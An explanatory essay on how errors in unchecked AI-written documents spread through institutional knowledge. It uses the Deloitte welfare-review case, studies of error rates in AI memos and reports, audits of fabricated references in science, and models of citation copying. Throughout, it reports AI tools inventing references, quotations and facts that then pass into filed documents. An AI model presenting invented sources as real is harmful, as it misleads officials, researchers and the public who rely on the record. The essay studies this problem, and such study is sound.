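# How errors in unchecked AI-generated documents spread through institutional knowledge

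## What it means for an error to enter institutional knowledge

Governments, companies and scientific fields keep much of what they know in a *document store*, the body of reports, notes, wiki pages and papers that they treat as their knowledge. New documents draw on old ones, as when an analyst takes a figure from last year's report, a ministry cites a consultant or a scientist cites a review article. Since 2023 people have written a growing share of these documents with generative AI, which produces fluent text by predicting likely wording and sometimes invents facts, quotations and sources. If nobody checks the text against its sources, these inventions enter the store. Later authors can then copy them, officials can act on them, and AI systems that search the store can repeat them.

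### The Deloitte report

An Australian case from 2025 is unusually well documented because the government released much of the correspondence under freedom of information law. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. The fee was 440,000 Australian dollars, about US$290,000, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report on 4 July. The Final Report was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025).

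The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. By Deloitte's account, however, the errors entered after the research was over, during work that most people would call clerical. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, the firm explained that its staff had also used AI for two "publishing related tasks". They pasted in a finished summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one. They also pasted in their source list and draft footnotes and asked the tool to complete the citations in line with a style guide. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but not all.

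The client had a chance to catch the invented works before delivery. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections three days before the report was due to be delivered. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers. The invented works had no links, so checking the footnote links would not have exposed them.

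Christopher Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, exposed the errors and alerted the press. On 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, a journalist sent the department a list of works that did not seem to exist. Deloitte's first explanation, in a draft press statement that day, was that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". The statement did not mention AI. Deloitte attributed the errors to AI eleven days later, in the letter to the Department of Finance. A second file from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contains a reply from its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw. She objected that Deloitte had never told her department about the cause and demanded repayment of the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid that sum, less than a quarter of the contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s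 unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Australian political party The Greens. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that they had learned of the errors from the media.

### Naming the errors

A *claim* is one statement in a document that can be true or false by itself, such as a figure, a date or a description of what a source says. A single footnote contains several claims: that the work exists, that the named person wrote it, and that the cited pages support the sentence the footnote is attached to. A *source check* compares a claim with the original source it is based on.

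The most obvious fault in the Final Report was its *fabricated references*, citations of works that do not exist. Six footnotes cited a 2021 book on welfare law, naming a real publisher and a real author, Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor at Rudge's university. Crawford confirmed that neither this book nor a second one Deloitte had cited under her name existed. An article attributed to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, did not exist either.

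A *quotation error* occurs when an author cites a real work for something it does not contain. Deloitte's staff had summarised Amato, a leading case about "robodebt", the Australian government's unlawful automated welfare debts. The published summary attributed two sentences on the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order by "Justice Davis". The judge was Jennifer Davies, her order has no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quotation appears nowhere in it.

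Other quotation errors are harder to settle. A library search exposes an invented book in minutes, but people who have read the same real article can still disagree about whether it supports a sentence. The journalist also alleged that Deloitte had cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney in support of a modular computer system, although Carney argued against rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte corrected the article's title but rejected the rest of the complaint as "largely academic in nature", arguing that a modular system would leave more room for human judgment.

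An *omission* leaves out something a reader needs while the document still looks complete. In the law review article *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), Eldar Haber counts omissions among the most insidious errors of generative AI and gives the example of a legal memo that lacks the controlling precedent. Deloitte's July report omitted any disclosure of AI use. Source checks often miss omissions because they start from the claims on the page.

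An *unchecked document* is one that someone files or publishes without anyone comparing its claims with their sources. Deloitte changed its account of whether it had properly checked its AI output. In September the firm told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output. In October its chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Nobody can have compared some of the claims with their source, because they cite a book that does not exist.

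The department eventually checked each reference in the Final Report and marked 46 of about 140 entries for review. Many of the 46 had small faults, such as a missing co-author or a superseded edition. The department checked whether each work existed and whether its details were right, but not whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The checking was also inconsistent. Deloitte had given the wrong number for the same ombudsman's report in five footnotes, and the department flagged three of them but passed the other two as accurate.

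The last type is the *inherited error*, which a document copies from an earlier one. The invented Crawford book already appears in Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the June Statement of Assurance. The department's check found more of the same errors in both documents, including a range of sections that the Social Security Act does not contain and an accounting article with its two authors' first names swapped. Two writers rarely make such an odd mistake independently, so one document probably drew on the other, or both drew on a common list. The released correspondence does not show which. Deloitte ran the footnotes of both documents through the same AI tools, so the errors may all have come from that step.

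### Entry, reuse and reliance

An error can enter a document, a later document can reuse it, and a decision can rest on it. People who worry about AI errors in official documents often treat these three events as one, but each needs its own evidence. The Deloitte case provides strong evidence that errors entered a document, but only weak evidence that later documents reused them or that decisions rested on them.

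The only evidence of reuse in this case is the June and July documents, which the same team produced within weeks of each other. Reuse by people outside the team would matter far more.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' publication page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) states that officials had begun to act on the review's urgent findings. The review therefore did lead to decisions, but this doesn't establish whether any of them rested on a false claim. Rudge told Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done "the core analysis". A department spokesman disagreed, saying that the substance of the review stood and its recommendations had not changed.

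Neither side quite proves its point. Rudge relied on a disclosure that Deloitte added to the revised report, but that disclosure concerns the approved tool for analysing code. Deloitte traced the false citations to other tools, which its staff used for formatting. The invented footnotes are therefore weak evidence that the code analysis was wrong, but stronger evidence against the legal and policy argument they were supposed to support. Deloitte's assurance that nothing of substance changed in that argument is hard to accept without checking, because the firm kept its sentences and replaced their sources. It replaced the invented Crawford book with a real chapter that Crawford co-wrote for the same publisher in the same year, and a formatting tool could plausibly have garbled one into the other. The Adams replacement looks more like a search for new support than the correction of a typing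 error, because Deloitte replaced an invented article on social security with a real Adams article about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner and a general paper on regulation by two other scholars.

Establishing reliance requires showing that officials would have decided differently without the false claim. This is hard to show, and newspaper exposés rarely do it.

By contrast, there is plenty of evidence that errors enter institutional documents. Fortune (2025) reported similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a Canadian province a month after the Australian refund. Haber describes a White House health report of May 2025 with invented sources, which officials at first blamed on "formatting issues", and cites a database that held 979 court cases involving AI-fabricated material by March 2026. But these cases are on record because somebody caught the error, which often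 stopped it from spreading further. A collection of caught errors will therefore show many entries and few long chains of copying, however far errors have spread through documents that nobody has examined.

### What is old and what AI changes

People repeated errors well before there were language models, so the definition of an inherited error does not depend on computers. Scholars have long copied references from one another's bibliographies without opening the source, and people could go on citing a wrong figure from an official report after it had been corrected.

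AI changes how errors are copied, first by increasing the amount of text to check. One person can now produce in an afternoon a report too long for any colleague to check in a week. Even the Deloitte report, which took a team months to prepare, had 141 footnotes, and under the final timetable, the department had until the end of the next day to send comments.

Polished writing is also a much weaker sign of care than it used to be. Fahn and Li, in an essay for the University of Hong Kong that uses the Deloitte case, point out that length and coherence were once imperfect but informative signs of effort. A busy manager could skim a memo and judge how far to trust it by how polished it was. Now a fluent memo takes almost no effort to produce, and its truth remains uncertain until someone spends time checking it. Fahn and Li add that employers reward staff for producing documents but largely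 don't see the work of verifying them, so staff have reason to verify too little.

The least familiar change is that an author may misstate a source without having read it. In an ordinary misquotation, somebody misreads or misremembers a judgment, but nobody at Deloitte had to misread the Amato order for the error to occur. The team had a finished summary, the tool turned it into a different one, and whoever put the new version into the report either did not compare the two or missed the difference. This weakens a useful safeguard, because an institution usually checks an odd claim by asking the author where it came from, and an author who never read the source cannot answer.

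Haber offers a rough measure of how much more common fabricated citations have become in US federal courts. A search of federal court opinions from 1980 to 2022 found no lawyer sanctioned under Rule 11, the main rule on improper filings, for citing a nonexistent case. By mid-2025 there were more than 75 documented federal cases of fabricated citations. The search used a single narrow query, and judges and opposing lawyers now look for such citations in a way they didn't before, but neither seems enough to explain an increase from none to dozens.

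### Two accounts of the whole problem

Haber's "Invisible Ripple Effect" is the more detailed of two recent attempts to describe the whole process. In Haber's account, the process starts when individual professionals use consumer AI tools outside their institution's control. The output contains errors but looks entirely professional. Reviewers let the errors through, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how reliable machines are. Colleagues then cite the document, each citation gives the error more authority, and it spreads to other organisations and fields until nobody can tell it from established knowledge. Haber considers the objection that professionals have always made mistakes and that AI may reduce them overall. Haber replies that human mistakes are scattered and usually caught locally, whereas one model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers in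 many firms, who then seem to confirm one another.

That reply has a point, but it describes something other than inheritance. Haber's examples include faulty automated sports stories that one feed supplied to fifteen newspapers at once, and a study of AI coding tools in which 43 percent of invented software package names came up again when researchers repeated their queries. The coding tools made the same error afresh each time. In neither example did one author trust another's document. The difference matters in practice because withdrawing a bad report doesn't stop a model from making the same error again, and improving the model doesn't correct copies already on file.

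Haber acknowledges the gap in two footnotes. In the first, Haber grants that the effect is difficult to prove because the known examples are the ones that people detected, and warns that the absence of known cases does not show that none exist. The warning is fair, though it also makes the theory hard to refute. In the second, Haber concedes that the article has no formal method for detecting the effect, and says that a ripple differs from an ordinary mistake in its "persistence and systemic uptake". A researcher could at least observe those two properties by picking a known false claim and looking for it in later documents. Haber also assumes that errors become more frequent as models improve. This premise rests on a May 2025 newspaper article about models that have since been replaced, and the argument does not need it.

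In a June 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article, Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College describe "knowledge decay" within individual companies. The Next Web summarises the article in *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026). Employees use AI to produce polished work that contains mistakes or has little substance, colleagues lose time correcting or redoing it, and errors compound across teams until a company's shared knowledge deteriorates. Workers stop trusting internal documents, and institutional memory weakens as people rely on AI instead of building expertise. The remedy is more human checking, which reduces the savings that justified using AI.

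Both accounts are arguments, not measurements. The Next Web notes that no controlled study has tested knowledge decay and that the article synthesises existing evidence without new data. The word "compound" is also ambiguous. Errors can accumulate because employees keep adding new ones, so the total rises in step with the number of new documents, or because people copy existing errors, so the total can grow faster as errors accumulate. A company that only notices its documents getting worse cannot tell which is happening.

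The two accounts also differ on trust. Haber expects professionals to believe polished errors and pass them on, while Holweg and Davenport expect workers to become suspicious of everything in the company's files. Suspicion would slow the copying, since people do not build on documents they disbelieve, but staff would also have to recheck or rewrite the sound documents.

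## How many errors an unchecked AI report brings in

How fast a document store deteriorates depends first on how many errors each new document adds. Multiplying the number of claims in a document by the chance that any one of them is wrong gives a rough estimate of that number.

### The basic estimate

Suppose a report makes n claims, each wrong with probability p. The expected number of wrong claims is np. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't change the probability that others are wrong, the report has no errors with probability (1 − p)^n and at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

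A report with 300 claims and an error rate of 1% contains three errors on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^300, or about 5%, though a manager who hears "99% accurate" may expect most such reports to be error-free. For 95% of them to be error-free, the error rate would have to fall to about one claim in 5,850.

The np estimate holds however the errors are arranged, but the 95% figure depends on errors being independent, and often they aren't. A writer who misreads a table may repeat the wrong figure in the summary, the body and the conclusion. If errors always came in bunches of three and the bunches occurred independently, a 300-claim report would still average three errors, or one bunch, but the chance of at least one error would drop to about 63%. Clustering means that fewer documents contain errors, but those that do contain more of them on average. A reader who finds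 one error in a report therefore has good reason to look for more.

### Errors in investment memos

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, measured both the error rate per claim and the share of documents containing errors. They had four AI systems write a total of 1,440 memos, covering 30 public companies in each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each memo, the researchers gave the system official documents, such as the company's quarterly filing and earnings release, and told it to use only those and to write 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures.

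Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same bundle. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if it found evidence that contradicted the claim for the same company, period and accounting definition. Between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims were refuted, depending on the system, yet about four in ten memos contained at least one refuted claim.

| System | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos affected if errors were independent | Memos actually affected | Refuted claims per affected memo |
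|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% | 1.54 |

The independence formula is close for three of the systems but far off for Codex, whose errors were heavily clustered. Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the fewest affected memos. Of its 402 refuted claims, 132 were false statements that the company had not disclosed some figure. In a memo on Home Depot, Codex reported comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gave a rise of 0.8%. A single failure to find a number therefore produced several false claims. Twenty-five Codex memos had six or more refuted claims, while no other system had more than one such memo.

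The "refuted" label seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with it in 188 of 200 cases. Much less is known about the errors the software missed. Luo and colleagues describe an audit of 500 claims the software had labelled "verified", but their paper still has placeholders such as "[X1]" where the results should be. The software also left 5% to 11% of claims unresolved. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found statements about events after the reporting period. The software tended to leave these unresolved because nothing in the bundle contradicted them. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 1.2 to 1.8%.

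Even at the measured rates, a report with 300 claims would contain four or five contradicted ones. A report as dense as these memos would fit 300 claims into only about 6,000 words. The task was also easier than most office research, because somebody had already collected the right documents and given them to the system.

### What counts as a wrong claim

Measured error rates are much higher when an AI system finds its own sources and reviewers check whether those sources support what it wrote. The increase comes partly from the harder task and partly from the stricter check.

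*DealsFlow* (2026) describes an AI system that writes reports on startups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers rated all 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports. They found 84.2% of the claims fully supported and ten, about 4%, unsupported. Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The reviewers also found nine important omissions. Before discussing their ratings, they disagreed on 17 claims, so even careful source checks leave some doubt about the error rate.

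A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models that write reports with citations. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked. Scores for whether the linked pages supported the claims ranged from only 24% to 77% across the models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, had the highest score. A reader who clicks on a citation will nearly always reach a page on the right topic and may stop checking there.

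Most of these failures are partial. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) covers models that had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. An AI judge found that the quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model, and that few quotations were irrelevant to the claim or contradicted it. Often the quotation supported only part of a sentence, and the model had added the rest. The addition may well be true, but the reader cannot tell from the source.

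AI-written medical summaries have done worse when checked against an outside standard. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize medical evidence. For three older "deep research" agents, which search the web at length before writing, between 55% and 75% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. These percentages count whole conclusions, so they are comparable to the four in ten memos rather than the 1 to 2% of claims.

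Claims that nobody can check also make errors hard to count. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audits 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. A model has seen less text about an obscure subject, so its claims there are more likely to be wrong, and the evidence that would expose the errors is missing. The audit therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

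The estimated number of errors in a 300-claim report varies tenfold depending on how "error" is defined. The memo study's rates imply four or five claims that the report's sources contradict, while the *DealsFlow* rates imply about 12 claims without support and nearly 50 with less than full support. An institution that quotes an error rate for its reports should say which definition it uses.

### Whether error rates are falling

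Newer models make fewer errors per claim, at least in their developers' own tests. In a 2025 test on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, OpenAI found that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode. Later comparisons give only relative changes. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and found slightly fewer factual errors in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

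The share of responses containing an error has fallen more slowly than the share of claims that are false. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI found GPT-5.5's claims 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Someone who uses a better model to write longer reports may therefore file as many errors as before.

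The comparisons from GPT-5.4 onward also use an unusual sample, because OpenAI reran conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. A new model that made errors just as often, but in different places, could look better on this sample. The decline in error rates is credible because it has held across several releases, but an institution cannot use these tests to predict the error rate in its own long reports.

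### Fabricated references in the scientific literature

The number of errors entering the record can increase even as models improve, because people use the models for more of their writing and do not always check the output. The best evidence comes from science, where a researcher can check whether a cited work exists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers published since 2020. They took preprints, which researchers post before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). They also included a random tenth of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

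The team first searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to filter out references to news articles and other non-academic sources and to correct titles their software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real works always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched references was roughly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated. This method estimates how many references in a collection are fabricated, but it does not identify which ones.

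By August 2025 the excess of fabricated references had reached 0.21% of all references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. The paper suggests that people who had used AI mainly to polish prose began then to use tools that search for literature and insert citations. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated references.

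Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The total depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplied an estimated 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 fabricated references in August. They scaled up the PubMed Central figure from the one-tenth sample.

Even so, the researchers consider the total a lower bound, because they counted only titles that do not exist. They did not count quotation errors, and they could have missed invented works that enough other authors had already copied, because they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

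These references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Banning a few reckless authors would therefore remove few of these references. The more likely cause is that many authors accept a list of references suggested by AI, most of them real, without looking up each one.

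Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who screen submissions but do not specifically check reference lists. In the 30,981 rejected manuscripts that the team obtained, the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high as in accepted ones.

To test whether journals catch fabricated references, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions. Of the fabricated references in the preprints, 85.3% remained after editing and peer review. This figure leaves out any papers that editors rejected, perhaps partly because of their references.

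### Why another audit found far fewer

In the same month, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives their main figures, which show a similar rise. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz, too, found the sharpest increase in mid-2024. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and publishers had taken no action on more than 98%.

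The totals are very far apart. Topaz's team found about 4,000 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in a single month. (The exact figure is probably 4,046, which ThePrint gives in its interview with Topaz. Retraction Watch's article has 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.)

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. Topaz's audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, according to Practical Neurology, a trade publication. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so this rule removes many of the references most likely to be fabricated. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article said the audit excluded 23% of all references, about 25 million. The same reader described a 2025 materials science article with nine apparently fabricated references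 whose identifiers did not work.

The teams also counted differently. Topaz's group used AI to judge individual references and tested its judgments on 500 records. The test estimated precision, the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system found. The audit could therefore be right about nearly every case it reported and still have missed most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the old baseline, including cases that no one could prove individually. Their estimate would be too high if real but hard-to-find sources had become more common since 2022, although that is unlikely to explain a sudden rise in four different collections.

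The *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum and as good evidence of the trend. The Zhao estimate is the better guide to how many fabricated references enter the literature.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked peer-reviewed papers from four leading computer science conferences for references that cited nonexistent works or had badly wrong author lists. These usually made up less than 1% of references, but about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 and USENIX Security 2025 contained at least two.

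### The human baseline

People made errors of this kind at a high rate before they had AI. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies comparing statements in medical articles with the works they cited. Of 32,074 quotations and references, 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%). Major errors, where the cited work did not support the statement at all, made up 8.0% of the total, and minor errors made up 7.8%. Error rates varied widely between studies and had not improved over the previous decade.

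At those rates, a medical article with 40 references contains about seven quotation errors, three of them major. The right comparison for AI reports is a human literature that contains such errors.

The fairest comparison is with AI studies that also measure whether cited sources support the claims. In *DealsFlow*, 15.8% of cited claims had less than full support, which is close to the human total, and about 4% had none, which is below the human rate of major errors. The study covers only 240 claims from one system, in a different field and with different definitions. It suggests that a good AI system can be nearly as accurate as published medical authors, but it is far too small to show that AI does better.

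The 1 to 2% of refuted claims in the investment memos is not comparable to the human 16.9%, because Luo and colleagues counted only direct contradictions, and many of the memos' claims were figures that a system could copy from the filings. Zhao's figure of 0.27% of references in PubMed Central covers all papers, including those written without AI, so it does not show that fabricated references are a small addition to a much larger human problem. Experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite found that AI models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated, but those experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and no author had removed the obvious fabrications.

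The human figures also come from peer-reviewed articles, while an internal AI report that goes straight into a document store has had less scrutiny.

### Reports exposed by journalists and software companies

Cases reported in the news do little to help estimate an error rate. In 2025, Fortune reported on a health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador for almost 1.6 million Canadian dollars. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of research citations and stood by its recommendations, much as it had in Australia. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. Turning such counts into a rate would also require knowing how many comparable reports were examined and found clean, a number that exposés seldom include.

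Some well-known counts come from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. It announced more than 50 "hallucinations" at the ICLR 2026 conference and 100 in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The company profits when people worry about AI errors, and it chooses which documents to scan and which results to publicise. Still, its NeurIPS count does not look inflated. The conference accepts several thousand papers a year, so the rate that Russinovich and colleagues found would imply several hundred faulty references there, though their definition also includes real works with badly wrong author lists.

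## How errors are copied in the scientific literature

Counts of fabricated references measure how many errors enter the scientific literature, but not how many of those errors later authors copy. Copying is hard to observe because an author can learn of a work through someone else's article and then cite only the work itself. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls this "invisible triangular citation". The reference list can reveal the copying only if the copied reference contains a mistake.

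### What repeated misprints reveal

In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used misprints in citations to estimate how often scientists copy references. Their paper, *Read before you cite!*, examined citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The ISI database, a large index of scientific citations, contained about 4,300 citations of the paper, and 196 of them had misprints in details such as the page number. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

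Two authors who each take a reference's details from the original paper will rarely make the same mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of a coincidence at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number. That is too low, because people often get just one digit wrong, and a four-digit number allows only 36 such mistakes. Their fuller account, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, assumes about fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If all fifty were equally likely, each would appear about four times on average among 196 misprints, but the most common one appeared 78 times. Copying is the obvious explanation for the difference.

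The simplest estimate assumes that the 45 authors who each introduced a new misprint used the original paper, and that the other 151 copied the reference. That means 45/196, or 23%, used the original. Some of the 45 may have introduced their misprint while copying from another reference list, but Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) show in *Theory of citing* that the estimate still holds. Each misprint was copied an average of 151/45, or about 3.4, times. Authors who copy a reference can't tell whether it is misprinted, so each correct reference taken from the original should also be copied about 3.4 times. Citations taken from the original therefore make up 1/(1 + 3.4), or 23%, of the total.

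### A model of copying

Simkin and Roychowdhury also modelled how citations of a single work accumulate. Each new author goes through three steps:

1. The author comes across the work in a paper that already cites it, picked at random from all such papers.
2. With probability q, the author takes the citation details from the original work. Otherwise the author copies them from the citing paper, along with any misprint.
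3. In either case, the author makes a new misprint with probability m.

Suppose that T of the first N citations of a paper contain a misprint. The next author to cite the paper makes a new misprint with probability m, or accurately copies an old one with probability (1 − q)(1 − m)T/N, where 1 − q is the probability of copying an earlier citation. As citations accumulate, the share with misprints approaches m/(q + m − qm), or about m/q when misprints are rare. For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, 45 of 4,301 citations contain new misprints, so m is about 1%. In total, 196 contain misprints, which implies that q is 0.22.

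Copying multiplies citation errors by roughly 1/q, where q is the share of citations taken from the original paper. Scientists made a new misprint in about 1% of the citations studied, but 4.6% ended up with one. If everyone had gone back to the original, the share would have stayed at about 1%.

The model also implies that early errors spread much further than late ones, because each copy can itself be copied. With these values, by the 4,301st citation a misprint in the tenth would appear on average more than 100 times, and one in the thousandth about three times. A few misprints become very common while most stay rare, as Simkin and Roychowdhury found in the real citations.

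The share has not completely settled even at 4,301 citations, and correcting for this lowers the estimate of q to 17%. The engineers then repeated the exercise for eleven other well-known papers. Citations to all twelve papers contained 914 misprints, of which only 248 were distinct. Simulations gave values of q between 10% and 49% for individual papers, and a median of 18% if one value is assumed to hold for all of them. These results are the basis for the widely repeated claims that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it, and that authors copy 70 to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

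*Theory of citing* extends the idea to whole reference lists. In its model, a scientist picks a few recent papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. The model reproduces the very uneven distribution of citations among real papers without assuming that some papers are better than others. Other processes could produce the same distribution, so the fit does not prove that scientists work this way, but it suggests that a high citation count is poor evidence that many people have checked a paper independently.

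### Whether copying means not reading

An author who copies a reference may still have read the work. A physicist could have read Kosterlitz and Thouless years earlier and taken the reference from a colleague's paper to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit they cannot rigorously rule this out, but consider it rare. They argue that anyone who used a misprinted reference to look for the article would probably have noticed the mistake. They add that before the internet, copying a reference from a list took almost as much effort as typing it from the original.

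They count as a "reader" anyone who took the citation from a trusted source, either the original paper or a reliable database, which a person can do without reading a page. So the 20% is better understood as the share of authors who checked the reference. This is the share that matters for misprints, because an author who knows the paper well but copies the reference still passes the mistake on.

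The database introduced some of the misprints. Stegmann (2002), in a reply also titled *Read before you cite!*, looked up five papers that the database listed with the most common misprint, page 118 instead of 1181. Three of them gave the right page. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted citations against the original articles and found that 16, or 18%, were correct there. Stegmann's higher rate comes from only five citations with the same misprint, though data entry could easily drop a final digit repeatedly. Even if the database had produced all 78 cases of that misprint, the other 118 misprints would include only 44 distinct ones. The simple estimate would rise to 37%, and most citations would still be copies. Some authors also repeated their own misprints from one paper to the next, and allowing for this raises the estimate from 23% to 29%.

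In 1983, Broadus examined a sociobiology textbook that had one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article, according to a summary quoted in Gwern's *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*. Of 148 later papers that cited both the textbook and the article, 23% repeated the wrong title. The true rate of copying was probably higher, because authors could also have copied the correct title from somewhere else. Gwern suspects that Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate that 80% of citing authors hadn't read the paper they cited is too high, but also thinks that misprints have become a worse guide to whether authors read what they cite. Software now fills in citation details automatically, so an author can cite an unread work without introducing a misprint.

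### How citations built a belief about a muscle disease

Wrong page numbers do little harm, but false or weakly supported claims may spread in a similar way. To check, a researcher has to read what each paper says and follow its references. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, did this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) for a belief many researchers held about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. They believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the muscle. Greenberg collected every statement of this belief in English-language articles indexed in PubMed up to October 2007, and recorded which papers each statement cited. The resulting network contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

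Greenberg compared four papers whose experiments supported the belief with six whose experiments weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory. Three of the six critical papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical tissue section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Although nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical findings, later authors left them out. So did the laboratory behind the supportive papers, which never cited its own finding that β amyloid also appeared in other inflammatory muscle diseases.

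Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean the growth of a belief through citations of papers that contain no data on it. To measure this, he counted citation paths, which are chains of references leading from one paper to another. He found 220,553 paths supporting the belief. One review lay on 63% of them, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because each new citation can extend many existing chains. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while paths grew 777-fold. The concentration of paths in a few reviews is more informative, because someone who tried to trace the belief to its origin would usually pass through one of those reviews, which pointed to the supportive experiments and not to the others.

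Some authors also cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Twenty-seven papers said, sometimes as a possibility and sometimes as fact, that β amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. They supported this with 37 citations, but nine of those were to papers that did not address the order of events. One paper presented the sequence as fact and cited an earlier paper that had only suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes". Anyone who relied on the later paper would have inherited this quotation error.

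Three other papers cited a study as confirming the belief, although the study had found none of the proteins in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of citations supporting the belief.

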